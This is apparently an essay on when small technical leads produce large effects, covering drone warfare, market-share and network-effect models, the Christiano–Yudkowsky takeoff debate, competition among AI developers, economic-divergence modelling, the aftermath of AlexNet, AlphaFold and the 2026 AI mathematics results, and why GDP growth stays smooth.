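Analysts disagree about whether the trends in Ukraine amount to a military revolution. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that together they meet the criteria for one. Mandle (2026), writing for the US Army War College, argues instead that drones offer tactical advantages but have not fundamentally changed strategic outcomes, and that a revolution may depend on fully autonomous weapons. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* is also sceptical, and repeats Biddle's list of six inventions that people called revolutionary too soon.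 The list includes the machine gun, the aeroplane and the atomic bomb, all of which eventually changed war a great deal.

Much of the disagreement is about which effect to measure. In about three years, drones have changed how soldiers die and how they move near the front, which is abrupt by military standards. They have had far less effect on which side holds territory. Krepinevich's other conditions have partly been met, since Ukraine made its drone forces a separate branch of the military in 2024.

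The United States is reorganising without having fought such a war. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed forces' drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Each service will set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). Creating the command requires legislation, and the services must set up careers in robotics, so Horowitz would expect reorganising to be a bigger obstacle than the price of the drones.

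English archers beat the French with the longbow at Crécy in 1346, 69 years before an outnumbered English army used it to beat them at Agincourt in 1415. Hegseth named the project after Agincourt and described the longbow as a new technology there. By Krepinevich's account, France did not properly adapt until late in the fifteenth century.

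## When does a small lead in performance become a large lead in impact?

On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray each filed papers describing a telephone at the US Patent Office. Bell received the patent three weeks later. Gray's design was similar, but his reward was far smaller. In a patent race, a lead of a few hours can be worth as much as a lead of several years.

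In most markets, the second-best product still sells. The number of buyers depends on how strongly they respond to a difference in quality.

### From a lead to a market share

Economists often describe a choice between two products with this formula:

share = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−b × lead))

Here the lead is how many quality points one product is ahead of the other, and b measures how strongly buyers respond to each point.

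| Lead in quality | b = 0.1 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 48% | 38% | 27% | 1% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 52% | 62% | 73% | 99% |
| 5 | 62% | 92% | 99% | 100% |

Suppose a product goes from one point behind its rival to one point ahead. If b is 0.1, few customers switch, but if b is 5, the product goes from almost no customers to almost all of them. As in Lanchester's model of battle, results change fastest when the two sides are nearly equal. The choice between products also fits the threshold model, with each buyer choosing the product once its lead over the rival reaches that buyer's threshold.

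b is large only when people can switch easily and all want the product for much the same purpose. Varied needs make b small, which is one reason the best restaurant in a city doesn't put the others out of business. The restaurant also has limited tables, and a leader that can serve only a tenth of the market can't take more than that, whatever b is.

A higher price can shrink or cancel a performance lead. If a product is five points better than its rival but buyers would give up four points to avoid its higher price, its effective lead is one point. With b at 0.5, its share falls from 92 to 62 per cent.

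### Copies, networks and profits

The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in 1981 why a few performers earn so much more than others who are nearly as good. Hearing two mediocre singers is not as good as hearing one excellent singer, so listeners prefer the best. That preference matters much more when one performance can reach everybody at little extra cost. Around 1800 the soprano Elizabeth Billington reportedly earned £10,000 in a season. The economist Alfred Marshall later thought other singers were unlikely to earn much more while they could reach only people within range of their voices. Recording removed that limit. Software is even cheaper to copy, although running an AI model for each new customer still takes computer chips and electricity.

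A product can also become more valuable because other people use it. W. Brian Arthur, another economist, showed in 1989 how such network effects can turn chance into a lasting lead. Suppose buyers arrive in random order, half preferring technology A by 10 points and half preferring B by 10 points, and each earlier user of a technology makes it worth one point more. Once A is 11 users ahead, even people who would otherwise prefer B choose A, and B never gains another user. On average, one of the two technologies locks in the market after 121 buyers, although neither is better.

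If A is now two points better for everyone, it locks in the market once it is 9 users ahead, while B has to get 13 ahead. A therefore wins with probability 13 ÷ 22, or about 59 per cent. One technology still ends up with all the new buyers, but about 41 per cent of the time it is B, the worse one.

People disagree about how often worse technologies have won. VHS video recorders beat Sony's Betamax, which many people thought had a better picture. But the first VHS tapes could record for two hours and the first Betamax tapes for only one, so buyers who wanted to record a film had a good reason to choose VHS.

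A leader can also spend its extra profit on extending its lead. If reinvestment adds 20 per cent to the lead each year and imitation removes 30 per cent, the lead shrinks by about 10 per cent a year. If imitation removes only 10 per cent, the lead grows by about 10 per cent a year and doubles in roughly seven years.

Prizes for being first are spread more evenly when there are many of them, rather than just one, as there was for Bell and Gray. In Bitcoin, a digital currency that runs without a central company, miners' computers compete about every ten minutes to add the next batch of transactions, and the winner takes the whole reward. Each contest is a lottery in which the chance of winning is proportional to computing power, so a miner with 1 per cent more power than a rival earns about 1 per cent more over a year.

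### Amazon and Bitcoin

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, expects AI with enormous effects to come after slightly worse AI with effects almost as large. In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, objected that technologies often don't develop this way. He asked for an example of an earlier company that had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and was now worth 10 per cent as much as Amazon. He also asked for a digital currency from a year before Bitcoin that used all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

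Christiano answered that Bitcoin was small even compared with the AI industry of 2021. He was happy to consider start-ups that had made sudden progress towards a technical goal, but thought they accounted for a very small share of technological progress. He had no strong view about whether an earlier system would contain 90 per cent of the technology, but claimed that it could do practically the same things. He would be surprised if a company spent a billion dollars on a project and was soon earning a hundred billion a year from it.

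Yudkowsky's examples are good evidence that having most of the ideas doesn't bring most of the reward. Book Stacks Unlimited, a shop in Cleveland, was selling books online before Amazon opened in 1995, but few people now remember it. Digital currencies before Bitcoin had also used several of its ideas. One of them, e-gold, moved about two billion dollars a year at its peak, but it was run by a company, which American prosecutors indicted in 2007. Bitcoin was able to survive because it added the idea e-gold lacked, a way to run a currency without a company that could be indicted.

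Amazon and Bitcoin are weaker evidence that impact arrives suddenly. The closest precursor to Amazon in 1998 was the same company a year earlier, when it sold about $148 million of goods, less than 0.01 per cent of US retail sales. It took more than twenty years to become one of the world's largest companies. Bitcoin had nearly all its important ideas when it started in 2009, but in 2010 someone paid 10,000 bitcoins for two pizzas, and the total value of all bitcoins did not reach a trillion dollars until 2021.

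Most of Amazon's lead disappears when we look at the whole industry instead of individual firms. According to the US Census Bureau, online shopping rose from under 1 per cent of retail sales in 2000 to about 4 per cent in 2009, 11 per cent in 2019 and 16 per cent in 2024. The sharpest rise came in spring 2020, when the pandemic closed shops. Book Stacks' founders would have been much richer if their company had beaten Amazon, but online shopping's share of retail sales might have been similar.

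Suppose two products each have a quality of 100, one improves to 101, and b is 5. The better product takes 99 per cent of the market, and its maker's income jumps because customers switch to it, but its users are only about 1 per cent better off than before.

Bitcoin is harder to judge because the answer depends on which industry you choose. It is a small part of all electronic payments, but it started the industry of digital currencies that no company controls, where there was no earlier trend to break. One critic raised the same difficulty about Christiano's view that progress is smooth where many people are working on it. After almost any surprise, one can say the inventor was working in an uncrowded field. Christiano replied that his prediction also covers very broad tasks that people care about a lot, such as making money, where he thinks an obscure technology rarely overtakes the best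 existing one quickly. That makes the prediction easier to test, because nobody can choose the field afterwards.

Another participant in the debate pointed out that no start-up had reached a value of a trillion dollars in under a decade. Anthropic, founded in 2021, has since done so. Investors valued it at about $1.75 trillion on its first day of public trading in November 2026. That was extraordinarily fast for a firm, but Anthropic raised and spent many billions on the way and competed throughout with OpenAI, which was selling similar models. Other companies could already do most of what Anthropic's models did.

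### Competition among AI developers

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's capabilities index in November 2026. That was five points above the previous record, or about four months of progress at the recent rate. Eight days after Fable 5.2's release, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

We can learn very little about b from a tie, because when the lead is zero, the formula gives each product half the market no matter how strongly buyers respond to quality. To estimate b, we need to see what buyers do when one model is clearly better.

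Many American companies use the best Chinese models with downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), even though these models are some months behind the best American ones. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that both start-ups and large firms were adopting them because they were cheap, easy to customise and worked well. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, a programming tool. The chairs were warning about a security risk, so they had a reason to stress how common the models were, but the companies they named are large enough to show that a worse model can win major customers.

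This is evidence against a winner-take-all market, at least for now. Quality may still matter a lot, because the price difference may offset a lead that buyers would otherwise care about. The value of b probably also varies between tasks. A firm may not notice which of two good models wrote short summaries of its customer emails, but it may pay a lot for the one that gets a difficult program right. Many companies can use different models for different tasks.

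Revenue is much more concentrated than these choices suggest. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026, by the writer Benjamin Todd's count. But revenue is a poor measure of how much people use each model. A company that runs a free Chinese model on its own computers may pay the developer nothing. Competition also lowers prices, so developers may earn far less than their models are worth to users, as Yudkowsky himself noted in 2021.

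AI chips have been a better example of a lasting lead. In the same debate, Christiano predicted that competitors would erode the high markup on Nvidia's chips, and that Nvidia would do worse than other companies exposed to AI. Instead, its gross margin rose from about 65 per cent of revenue in its 2022 financial year to 75 per cent in 2025, when it became the world's most valuable company. Programmers had written a lot of software for Nvidia's chips, which made other chips less convenient, much as in Arthur's model. Demand also grew faster than chip supply, so network effects were not the only reason the markup lasted.

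### When a lead keeps growing

Reinvestment could matter more between countries than between firms, because a country's whole economy can pay for its next round of AI. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, models two economies, a leader and a follower, that develop AI able to do any work people can do. The leader starts with an advantage that lasts between three months and two years, and the paper examines whether the gap closes afterwards.

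If there is enough hardware, two equations describe what happens next:

yearly change in technology gap = a × technology gap + β × deployment gap

yearly change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + d × deployment gap

The deployment gap is the difference in how widely the two economies use AI. If a is negative, the follower catches up by copying, and if it is positive, better AI helps the leader build still better AI. In the model, d is always negative, so a lead in deployment fades if nothing else sustains it. β is how much the leader learns from using AI, and ρ is how much improvements in the technology increase its use.

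The economies converge if a + d is below zero and

a × d > β × ρ

Suppose a and d are both −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, and the gaps eventually shrink by about 10 per cent a year. Raising β and ρ to 0.3 makes their product 0.09, and the gaps eventually grow by about 10 per cent a year, even though the follower copies just as fast. The model measures gaps as logarithms, so when a gap doubles, a leader that was 1.5 times as good as the follower becomes 2.25 times as good.

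Scarce hardware slows the leader because the leader can't use more AI than its chips and data centres can run. But it can spend its higher income on more hardware, learn from the extra use and pull further ahead. A shortage therefore helps the follower only if the leader's reinvestment is weak enough.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. About 21 per cent of runs converged, and about 51 per cent produced a hundredfold gap in income within twenty years. In the rest, the gap tended to grow slowly, and the leader was on average only 30 per cent richer after twenty years.

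These percentages depend on the ranges the parameters were drawn from, so they are not forecasts. The parameter *a* ranges from −0.3 to 0.5 and is positive in five eighths of the draws, meaning that a lead in technology is assumed to reinforce itself. It is more useful to compare the runs by the sign of *a*. Nearly four in five of the roughly 2,500 runs with a positive *a* reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about one in twenty of the roughly 1,500 runs with a negative *a*. More than half of the runs with a negative *a* converged, and nearly all the hundredfold gaps in that group came from reinvestment in hardware.

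The upper limit of 0.5 for a is a rough guess. It assumes that automating AI research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the quality of technology in the wider economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a gap after the follower has copied what it can. If only a tenth remained, the limit would be about 0.2.

The model also assumes that copying doesn't get easier as the gap widens. Sytsma notes that if it did, many gaps that grow without limit in the model would level off, though perhaps at a very large size. And the model leaves out accidents, misuse and loss of control over AI, any of which could restrict how widely the leader uses its systems.

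In some further runs, once the leader was five times as rich as the follower, the follower tried to hold it back, for example by restricting its supply of chips. The strongest version of this policy prevented 93 per cent of the hundredfold gaps when a was negative, but only 12 per cent when a was positive. A follower would therefore want to know early whether a is positive or negative. Chinese developers match American models after a short delay, which suggests that copying has been strong so far. But the leading American companies have better models that they haven't released, so the true gap may be wider than public tests show.

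## What followed the ImageNet result of 2012, AlphaFold and the mathematics results of 2026?

How much a technical lead matters depends on what people can do with the better result. At least three AI results have surprised specialists in the field: a program that labelled photographs in 2012, one that predicted the shapes of proteins in 2020, and hundreds of mathematical proofs in 2026. Specialists reacted quickly each time, but the effects on everyone else came years later or have not come yet.

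### Labelling photographs

ImageNet is a collection of millions of labelled photographs. It drew little attention for its first couple of years, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. From 2010 its creators ran a yearly contest in which programs made five guesses about what each photograph showed. A program's answer counted as an error if none of the five guesses was right.

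In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, now called AlexNet, in the ImageNet competition. Most strong entries looked for visual features that people had designed, while AlexNet learned its own from the photographs. Its error rate was 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up, according to Physea Labs' *What happened at the 2012 ImageNet competition?*. The previous year's winner had an error rate of 25.8 per cent.

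That large gap amounted to only a few years of progress. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* uses a slightly higher error rate of 16.4 per cent, for a version trained only on the contest's own photographs. The best error rate had fallen by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011. AlexNet cut it by another 9.4, or nearly four years of progress at that rate, and subtracting the year that had passed leaves a jump of three years. The jump is four years using the logarithm of the error rate and six using its reciprocal. Both are probably fairer measures, because the last few errors are the hardest to remove. But the trend is based on only two contests, and a longer one could have given quite a different answer.

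Computer vision researchers switched methods almost at once. Most entries in the 2013 contest used the same kind of network as AlexNet, and in 2014 nearly all did. In 2015 one team reached an error rate of 4.5 per cent, slightly better than the human benchmark in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. Switching was easy because AlexNet had trained in under a week on two graphics cards made for video games, its creators had released their code, and anyone could test a new network on the same photographs.

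Large revenues took much longer, with roughly a decade passing between the contest and the boom in spending. SenseTime, a Chinese company that was among the biggest sellers of computer vision, took in about $500 million in 2020 and made a heavy loss. Nvidia, which made AlexNet's graphics cards, sold $339 million of data-centre products in the year to January 2016, about $3 billion in the year to January 2020 and $115 billion in the year to January 2025. Most of the last increase came from language models, which grew out of the same switch to neural networks but are used for different tasks. These figures leave out some of the early benefit, because companies such as Google and Facebook added image recognition to existing products, some of them free.

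### Predicting the shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Since 1994 researchers have held a contest called CASP, in which teams predict shapes that experimenters have found but not yet published. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of the chain that a prediction puts in the right place.

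In the decade before 2018, the best team's median score on the hardest proteins stayed between about 30 and 40. DeepMind's first AlphaFold raised it to about 59 at the 2018 contest, CASP13. AlphaFold 2 raised it to 87 at CASP14 in 2020, and its median across all the proteins was 92, close to the accuracy of experiments.

The size of this jump depends on the year from which we measure earlier progress. The best score rose by about 19 points between 2016 and 2018. At that rate, the next 28 points would have taken about three years, but they took two, which put the result about one year ahead of the trend. If we average progress from 2006, at very roughly two points a year, the result was about twelve years ahead. Biologists were judging by the longer record, which may be why some who heard the results in 2020 said they were in shock.

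DeepMind released hundreds of thousands of predicted protein structures in July 2021 and later expanded the free database to more than 200 million. Experimenters had published about 130,000 different structures in half a century. One might have expected them to do fewer expensive experiments after the release.

Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found no noticeable fall after AlphaFold in the number of new experimental protein structures, or in papers reporting them. They add that continuing this work may not be efficient, since many of the scientists have secure jobs and may prefer to keep doing what they trained for. But the scientists were using AlphaFold. An experimenter can work out a structure faster by starting from a similar known one and adjusting it to fit the data. The use of such methods rose sharply for proteins with no similar experimental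 structure, where an AlphaFold prediction could be the starting point instead.

To measure AlphaFold's effect on other research, Hill and Stein compared two groups among 570,000 well-documented proteins. About 8 per cent already had an experimental structure, so AlphaFold revealed little about them. It provided much new information about the rest, and basic research on these rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to the first group.

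Some of that increase may be research that moved from one group to the other. If papers on the second group rose by 10 per cent while papers on the first fell by 8 per cent, the relative increase would be about 20 per cent, although total research might hardly have changed. It is better established that research changed direction. In a 2026 study of 245,396 experimental structures, Sun, Choi and Yin also found that AlphaFold 2 had moved attention towards more novel proteins.

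Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2*, report a larger effect on experiments. They traced citations through about five million papers, patents and other records, and compared researchers who built on AlphaFold with other structural biologists with similar earlier careers. The AlphaFold group submitted 45 to 49 per cent more experimental structures, but published only 2.5 per cent more papers.

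The first of these figures is hard to reconcile with Hill and Stein's flat total. If a fifth of experimenters had used AlphaFold and each had produced 47 per cent more structures because of it, the total would have risen by about 9 per cent, unless everyone else cut back. More likely, the scientists who adopted AlphaFold were already about to produce more. Matching scientists on their past careers cannot fully remove that difference, because it does not capture their plans. The Innovation Growth Lab, which published the study, also acknowledges support from Google DeepMind. The flat total seems the safer guide to AlphaFold's effect on the amount of experimental work.

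### Was approval the bottleneck?

In a September 2021 exchange with Christiano about AI takeoff, Yudkowsky wrote that AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding protein structures but had not much affected the real world. He argued that people could already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest was "bureaucratic time".

He was right that the effect outside research would be small, though the public database was then only two months old. Five years later, there is still little evidence of an effect on medicine. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson report that papers linked to AlphaFold are twice as likely as ordinary structural biology papers to be cited in a clinical article, but that researchers who use AlphaFold see no such increase across their work. Patents also cite AlphaFold research more often than ordinary structural biology research, but the increase is about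 the same as for other leading advances in the field.

However, few of these ideas have got far enough for a regulator to consider, so approval does not explain the delay well. Hill and Stein looked at published laboratory tests of whether a possible drug sticks to a protein, one of the first steps in finding a drug and long before a company seeks approval. Over three years, they found no shift in testing towards proteins whose structures AlphaFold had revealed. The data are noisy and leave out tests that companies keep secret, so the study could have missed a modest shift.

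A protein's structure shows where a drug might attach, but not whether blocking the protein would help a patient. For a little-studied protein, biologists may need years of basic research to find out. By contrast, designers of COVID-19 vaccines in January 2020 already knew which protein of the virus to copy, and earlier work on related viruses had shown how to keep it in a useful shape.

Trials test whether a drug works and is safe, so the remaining time is not just bureaucratic delay. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, many because they do not work or are not safe, and nobody yet knows how to predict which ones will fail. A regulator who skipped the trials would mostly approve drugs that fail. AI could shorten this stage by predicting a drug's effects on the whole body, but that is much harder than predicting a protein's shape.

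Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of DeepMind's work, started in 2021. Google DeepMind (2025) calls it one of the most exciting examples of AlphaFold's impact. Its head, Demis Hassabis, said in January 2025 that he hoped to have drugs in human trials by the end of that year. A year later, he changed the date to the end of 2026. In April 2026, Hill and Stein considered it too early to expect new drugs in trials, let alone on sale. Any large effect on patients would come in the 2030s if the drugs followed the usual timetable.

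### The mathematics of 2026

OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems in mathematics and, on 6 October 2026, released manuscripts on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the manuscripts fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27 per cent. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the manuscripts and repaired 14. In November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, used unreleased Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

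djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four. Since the old pace was less than one a year, 32 problems are worth at least 34 years of progress. That would be a jump of more than 33 years if it had happened in one step, but it was a run of results from several models, so it is better to call it a sharp change in the rate.

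An older estimate gives a similar baseline. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that well-known conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, so in a list of 100 open ones, roughly one would be resolved every 17 months. Less famous problems were solved faster. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of questions, many of them obscure. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 of them moved from "open" to "solved" on a website that tracks them, according to Quanta Magazine (2026), though some had been solved years before the website recorded it.

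Counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results among djbinder's top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. Leech and colleagues give almost the same share, 21 per cent, for OpenAI's 372. One might have expected most of the AI results to be counterexamples, since a computer can search through many candidates and needs only one to refute a general claim.

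### How a steady index can accompany a burst

AI systems had improved much less abruptly on general tests. Scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models without this ability had gained 6 points a year.

The way Epoch AI scores mathematics tests helps to explain how the two can go together. It assumes that a model's chance of solving a problem is

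chance = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

where a measures how sharply the chance depends on ability. Suppose there are 100 open problems of equal difficulty, a is 0.2, and ability rises by a steady 7 points every half-year.

| Years | Ability minus difficulty | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −35 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −28 | 0 |
| 1 | −21 | 1 |
| 1.5 | −14 | 6 |
| 2 | −7 | 20 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 50 |
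| 3 | 7 | 80 |

Almost no problems are solved in the first year, and then 30 are solved within six months, although ability rises no faster than before. This is the same threshold model, applied to problems instead of users.

Real problems vary in difficulty, which should spread the burst out. But everyone who has tried to solve a famous open problem has failed, so hardly any of these problems are easy. An AI system slightly worse than the best mathematicians can improve for years without solving any of them. Once it passes that level, it can start solving problems that have built up over decades.

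It can also try all the problems at once. A hard problem may have only a handful of human experts, each able to work on a few problems in a lifetime. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each of the 372 results took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If each failed attempt cost as much, trying all 4,000 problems would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million. In August, OpenAI had put the cost of finding solutions to ten major problems at about $2,000 in total, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

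The index also rose less steadily than its long-run slope suggests. Epoch AI scored the first reasoning model at about 137, and a rise of 14 points a year from there would have brought the index to 167 by November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe as above the earlier trend. Because the index covers many subjects, faster progress in one of them can be hard to see. In April, Epoch AI had found that progress was speeding up in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and warned that other work might not have sped up as much. The models behind the October and November results were unreleased, so public scores would not have shown how good they were.

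We cannot tell from the count of solved problems how much each of these causes contributed. A researcher could find out by giving older and newer models the same open problems and the same computing budget.

### Answers without understanding

On 11 September 2026, before the largest wave of results, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration opposing AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark. Tao, one of the 25, posted the text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems but argue that a solution is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

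The medallists' argument depends on how mathematicians used to solve problems. A person who settled a famous question had nearly always found a new idea on the way. Others then studied the idea, simplified it and connected it with other work, until a student could learn it from a textbook. Decades or centuries later, a few such ideas became tools for everybody. Counting solved problems was therefore a fair way to measure progress in understanding. If a company trains a system to produce solutions directly, the count can rise quickly while people understand little more than before. The medallists also worry that earlier work will go uncredited, and about students, who have traditionally learned by working on such problems.

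Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that the meaning of understanding has changed before. Mathematicians' classification of objects called finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret what AI produces in much the same way. The example is a good one, although his employer is one of the companies the medallists were criticising.

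The October release gave some support to both sides. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the next day that people apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. One proof settled the unique games conjecture, which is roughly the claim that for many problems of finding the best arrangement, it is impractically hard to get even slightly closer to the best answer than known methods do. Aaronson's wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help, but when she asked an AI model for some of the paper's missing claims, the model pieced them together from different parts of the text. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer was stunned to find a favourite technique of his in the solutions to two completely different problems. So the proofs contain ideas that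 people can recognise, and AI may help to explain the proofs as well as find them.

Aaronson knew of no direct practical implications outside mathematics. Some of the theorems confirmed what researchers already believed, so anyone who needed the result had probably been assuming it. Others are improvements only in theory. For example, one new method computes the Fourier transform in fewer steps than anyone thought possible. The transform splits a signal into its frequencies and is among the most widely used calculations in engineering. But by Aaronson's formula, ignoring any overhead, the new method would save less than one part in a trillion of the steps on a signal of a billion numbers.

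Aaronson has no doubt that some of the ideas would prove useful once mathematicians understood them. He also allows that AI systems might understand and apply them without mathematicians. In that case, the ideas could have practical effects even if the medallists' complaint remained justified.

### Cheap to check, cheap to use

Effects came fastest where people could easily check a result and use it, as with AlexNet. A researcher could measure a network's errors on labelled photographs in an afternoon and then build on the same code, and the field changed its methods in about two years.

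Mathematical proofs are now easy to check but still hard to put to use, because verifying a theorem does not show an engineer what it is useful for. Leech and colleagues report that 42 per cent of the October results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Epoch AI has published a set of open problems chosen so that a program can check any proposed solution. Easy checking probably helps to explain why so many results appeared at once, since nobody had to spend months refereeing each one first.

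AlphaFold offers the best comparison because its effects differed between tasks even though its predictions were equally free for each. Experimenters quickly took up predicted structures as starting points, and they soon find out if a structure is badly wrong because it will not fit their measurements. A drug developer has to learn what the protein does, make a molecule and test it, and Hill and Stein found no change in that work.

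These are only three cases, and all are famous because the technical result was impressive. Low cost does not guarantee use. A drug company can download an AlphaFold structure for free and still have no good reason to use it, just as a shipping line could have copied the *Great Eastern* without having a good reason to.

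## Why do GDP figures stay smooth when single industries change abruptly?

US airlines switched to the DC-3 abruptly, but the change isn't visible on a graph of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces for final use. One reason is that airlines were a small industry. Such changes also disappear in the total because when an industry becomes much more productive, people usually end up spending a smaller share of their money on it, so its later progress counts for less.

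### How the total adds up

To calculate GDP, statisticians add up spending on finished goods and services. They then take out price changes, which leaves real GDP, a measure of quantities. For small changes,

growth in real GDP ≈ sum over all products of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

If haircuts are 1 per cent of spending and people get 10 per cent more of them, real GDP rises by 0.1 per cent.

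In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved a similar result for productivity, the output an industry gets from given inputs:

growth in GDP ≈ (industry's sales ÷ GDP) × growth in the industry's productivity

In an example from *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025), a technology that accounts for 20 per cent of spending becomes 10 per cent less productive, and output eventually falls by about 2 per cent.

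Hulten's formula counts an industry's sales to other firms as well as to consumers, because when a power company cuts its costs, steel and bread also become cheaper. The industries' weights therefore add up to more than one, as *How production networks amplify economic growth* (2018) explains. If total sales are twice GDP, a 1 per cent productivity gain in every industry raises GDP by about 2 per cent.

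### A ten-thousandfold improvement in 1 per cent of the economy

Hulten's result is only an approximation for large changes, because they can alter the spending shares. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) shows that the error depends partly on how easily buyers can substitute one product for another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is 1 (the Cobb-Douglas case), people buy more of a product in proportion to the fall in its price, so its share of spending stays the same. If it is 0.5, the products are complements, so people buy only a little more of the one that gets cheaper, and its share falls.

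Suppose an industry makes 1 per cent of what consumers buy and becomes x times as productive, while all workers and machines stay in the industries they were in. Then

Cobb-Douglas: new GDP ÷ old GDP = x^0.01

elasticity of 0.5: new GDP ÷ old GDP = 1 ÷ (0.99 + 0.01 ÷ x)

| Industry's productivity | Change in GDP, Cobb-Douglas | Change in GDP, elasticity 0.5 | Industry's new share of spending, elasticity 0.5 |
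|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as high | +2.3% | +0.9% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 times as high | +9.6% | +1.0% | 0.0001% |
| a tenth as high | −2.3% | −8.3% | 9.2% |

When an industry's product complements other goods, a tenfold rise in output cuts its relative price to a hundredth, so spending on the industry falls to about a tenth. The next thousandfold improvement adds only 0.1 per cent to GDP, because people already have nearly as much of the product as they can use. If workers can move to other industries, the two gains are somewhat larger, at 1.4 and 2.0 per cent. By the same reasoning, an unlimited supply of software, which makes up about 2 per cent of US GDP, might make the country only a few per cent richer.

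These figures assume that statisticians keep updating the prices they use as weights. If they kept the prices from before the improvement, the industry that improved 10,000-fold would appear to raise GDP about a hundredfold. American statisticians used fixed prices until 1996, and by then the collapse in computer prices had made the results misleading. They now update the weights every quarter, which works well when prices fall over several years. A very large jump between two quarters could still distort the result, but no large industry has improved that fast.

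### Why slow industries take over the budget

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol explained why industries that do not improve become more expensive relative to those that do. When factories become more productive, they can pay higher wages. Hospitals then have to raise nurses' pay to keep them, even though each nurse looks after no more patients than before. This makes hospital care more expensive relative to factory goods, but people still want it, so it takes a growing share of their income. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* notes that televisions and food are poor substitutes for health care and education.

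Suppose people initially spend half their money on goods, whose productivity rises by 10 per cent a year, and half on services, whose productivity never changes. The economy at first grows by about 5 per cent a year. If the elasticity of substitution between goods and services is 0.5 and workers can move between the two industries, then after 48 years the goods industry is a hundred times as productive but takes only 9 per cent of spending. Its productivity still rises by 10 per cent a year, but the economy now grows by only 0.9 per cent.

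The effect is milder in real economies but still substantial. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that it reduced total US productivity growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points.

It may also help explain why US growth has been so steady. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones notes that growth has stayed at roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years, through electrification, cars and computers. A desktop computer gives its owner 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s without making them 100 million times as productive.

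### The price of light

The accounts can also miss an improvement altogether. In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996), the economist William Nordhaus calculated the price of light itself, rather than of candles, lamp oil or electricity. A thousand lumen-hours, roughly what an old 100-watt bulb gives in 40 minutes, cost about 40 cents in 1800 and about an eighth of a cent in 1992. An average worker needed more than five hours to earn that much light in 1800, and less than half a second in 1992.

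A conventional price index would have shown the price of lighting rising three- to fivefold over the same period. Nordhaus estimates that it would have overstated the rise by a factor of between 900 and 1,600. Most of the error arose when people switched from one kind of lighting to the next. If a new lamp costs a dollar an evening to use, as candles did, but gives ten times as much light, the price of light has fallen by 90 per cent, even though an index that simply replaces candles with lamps shows no change.

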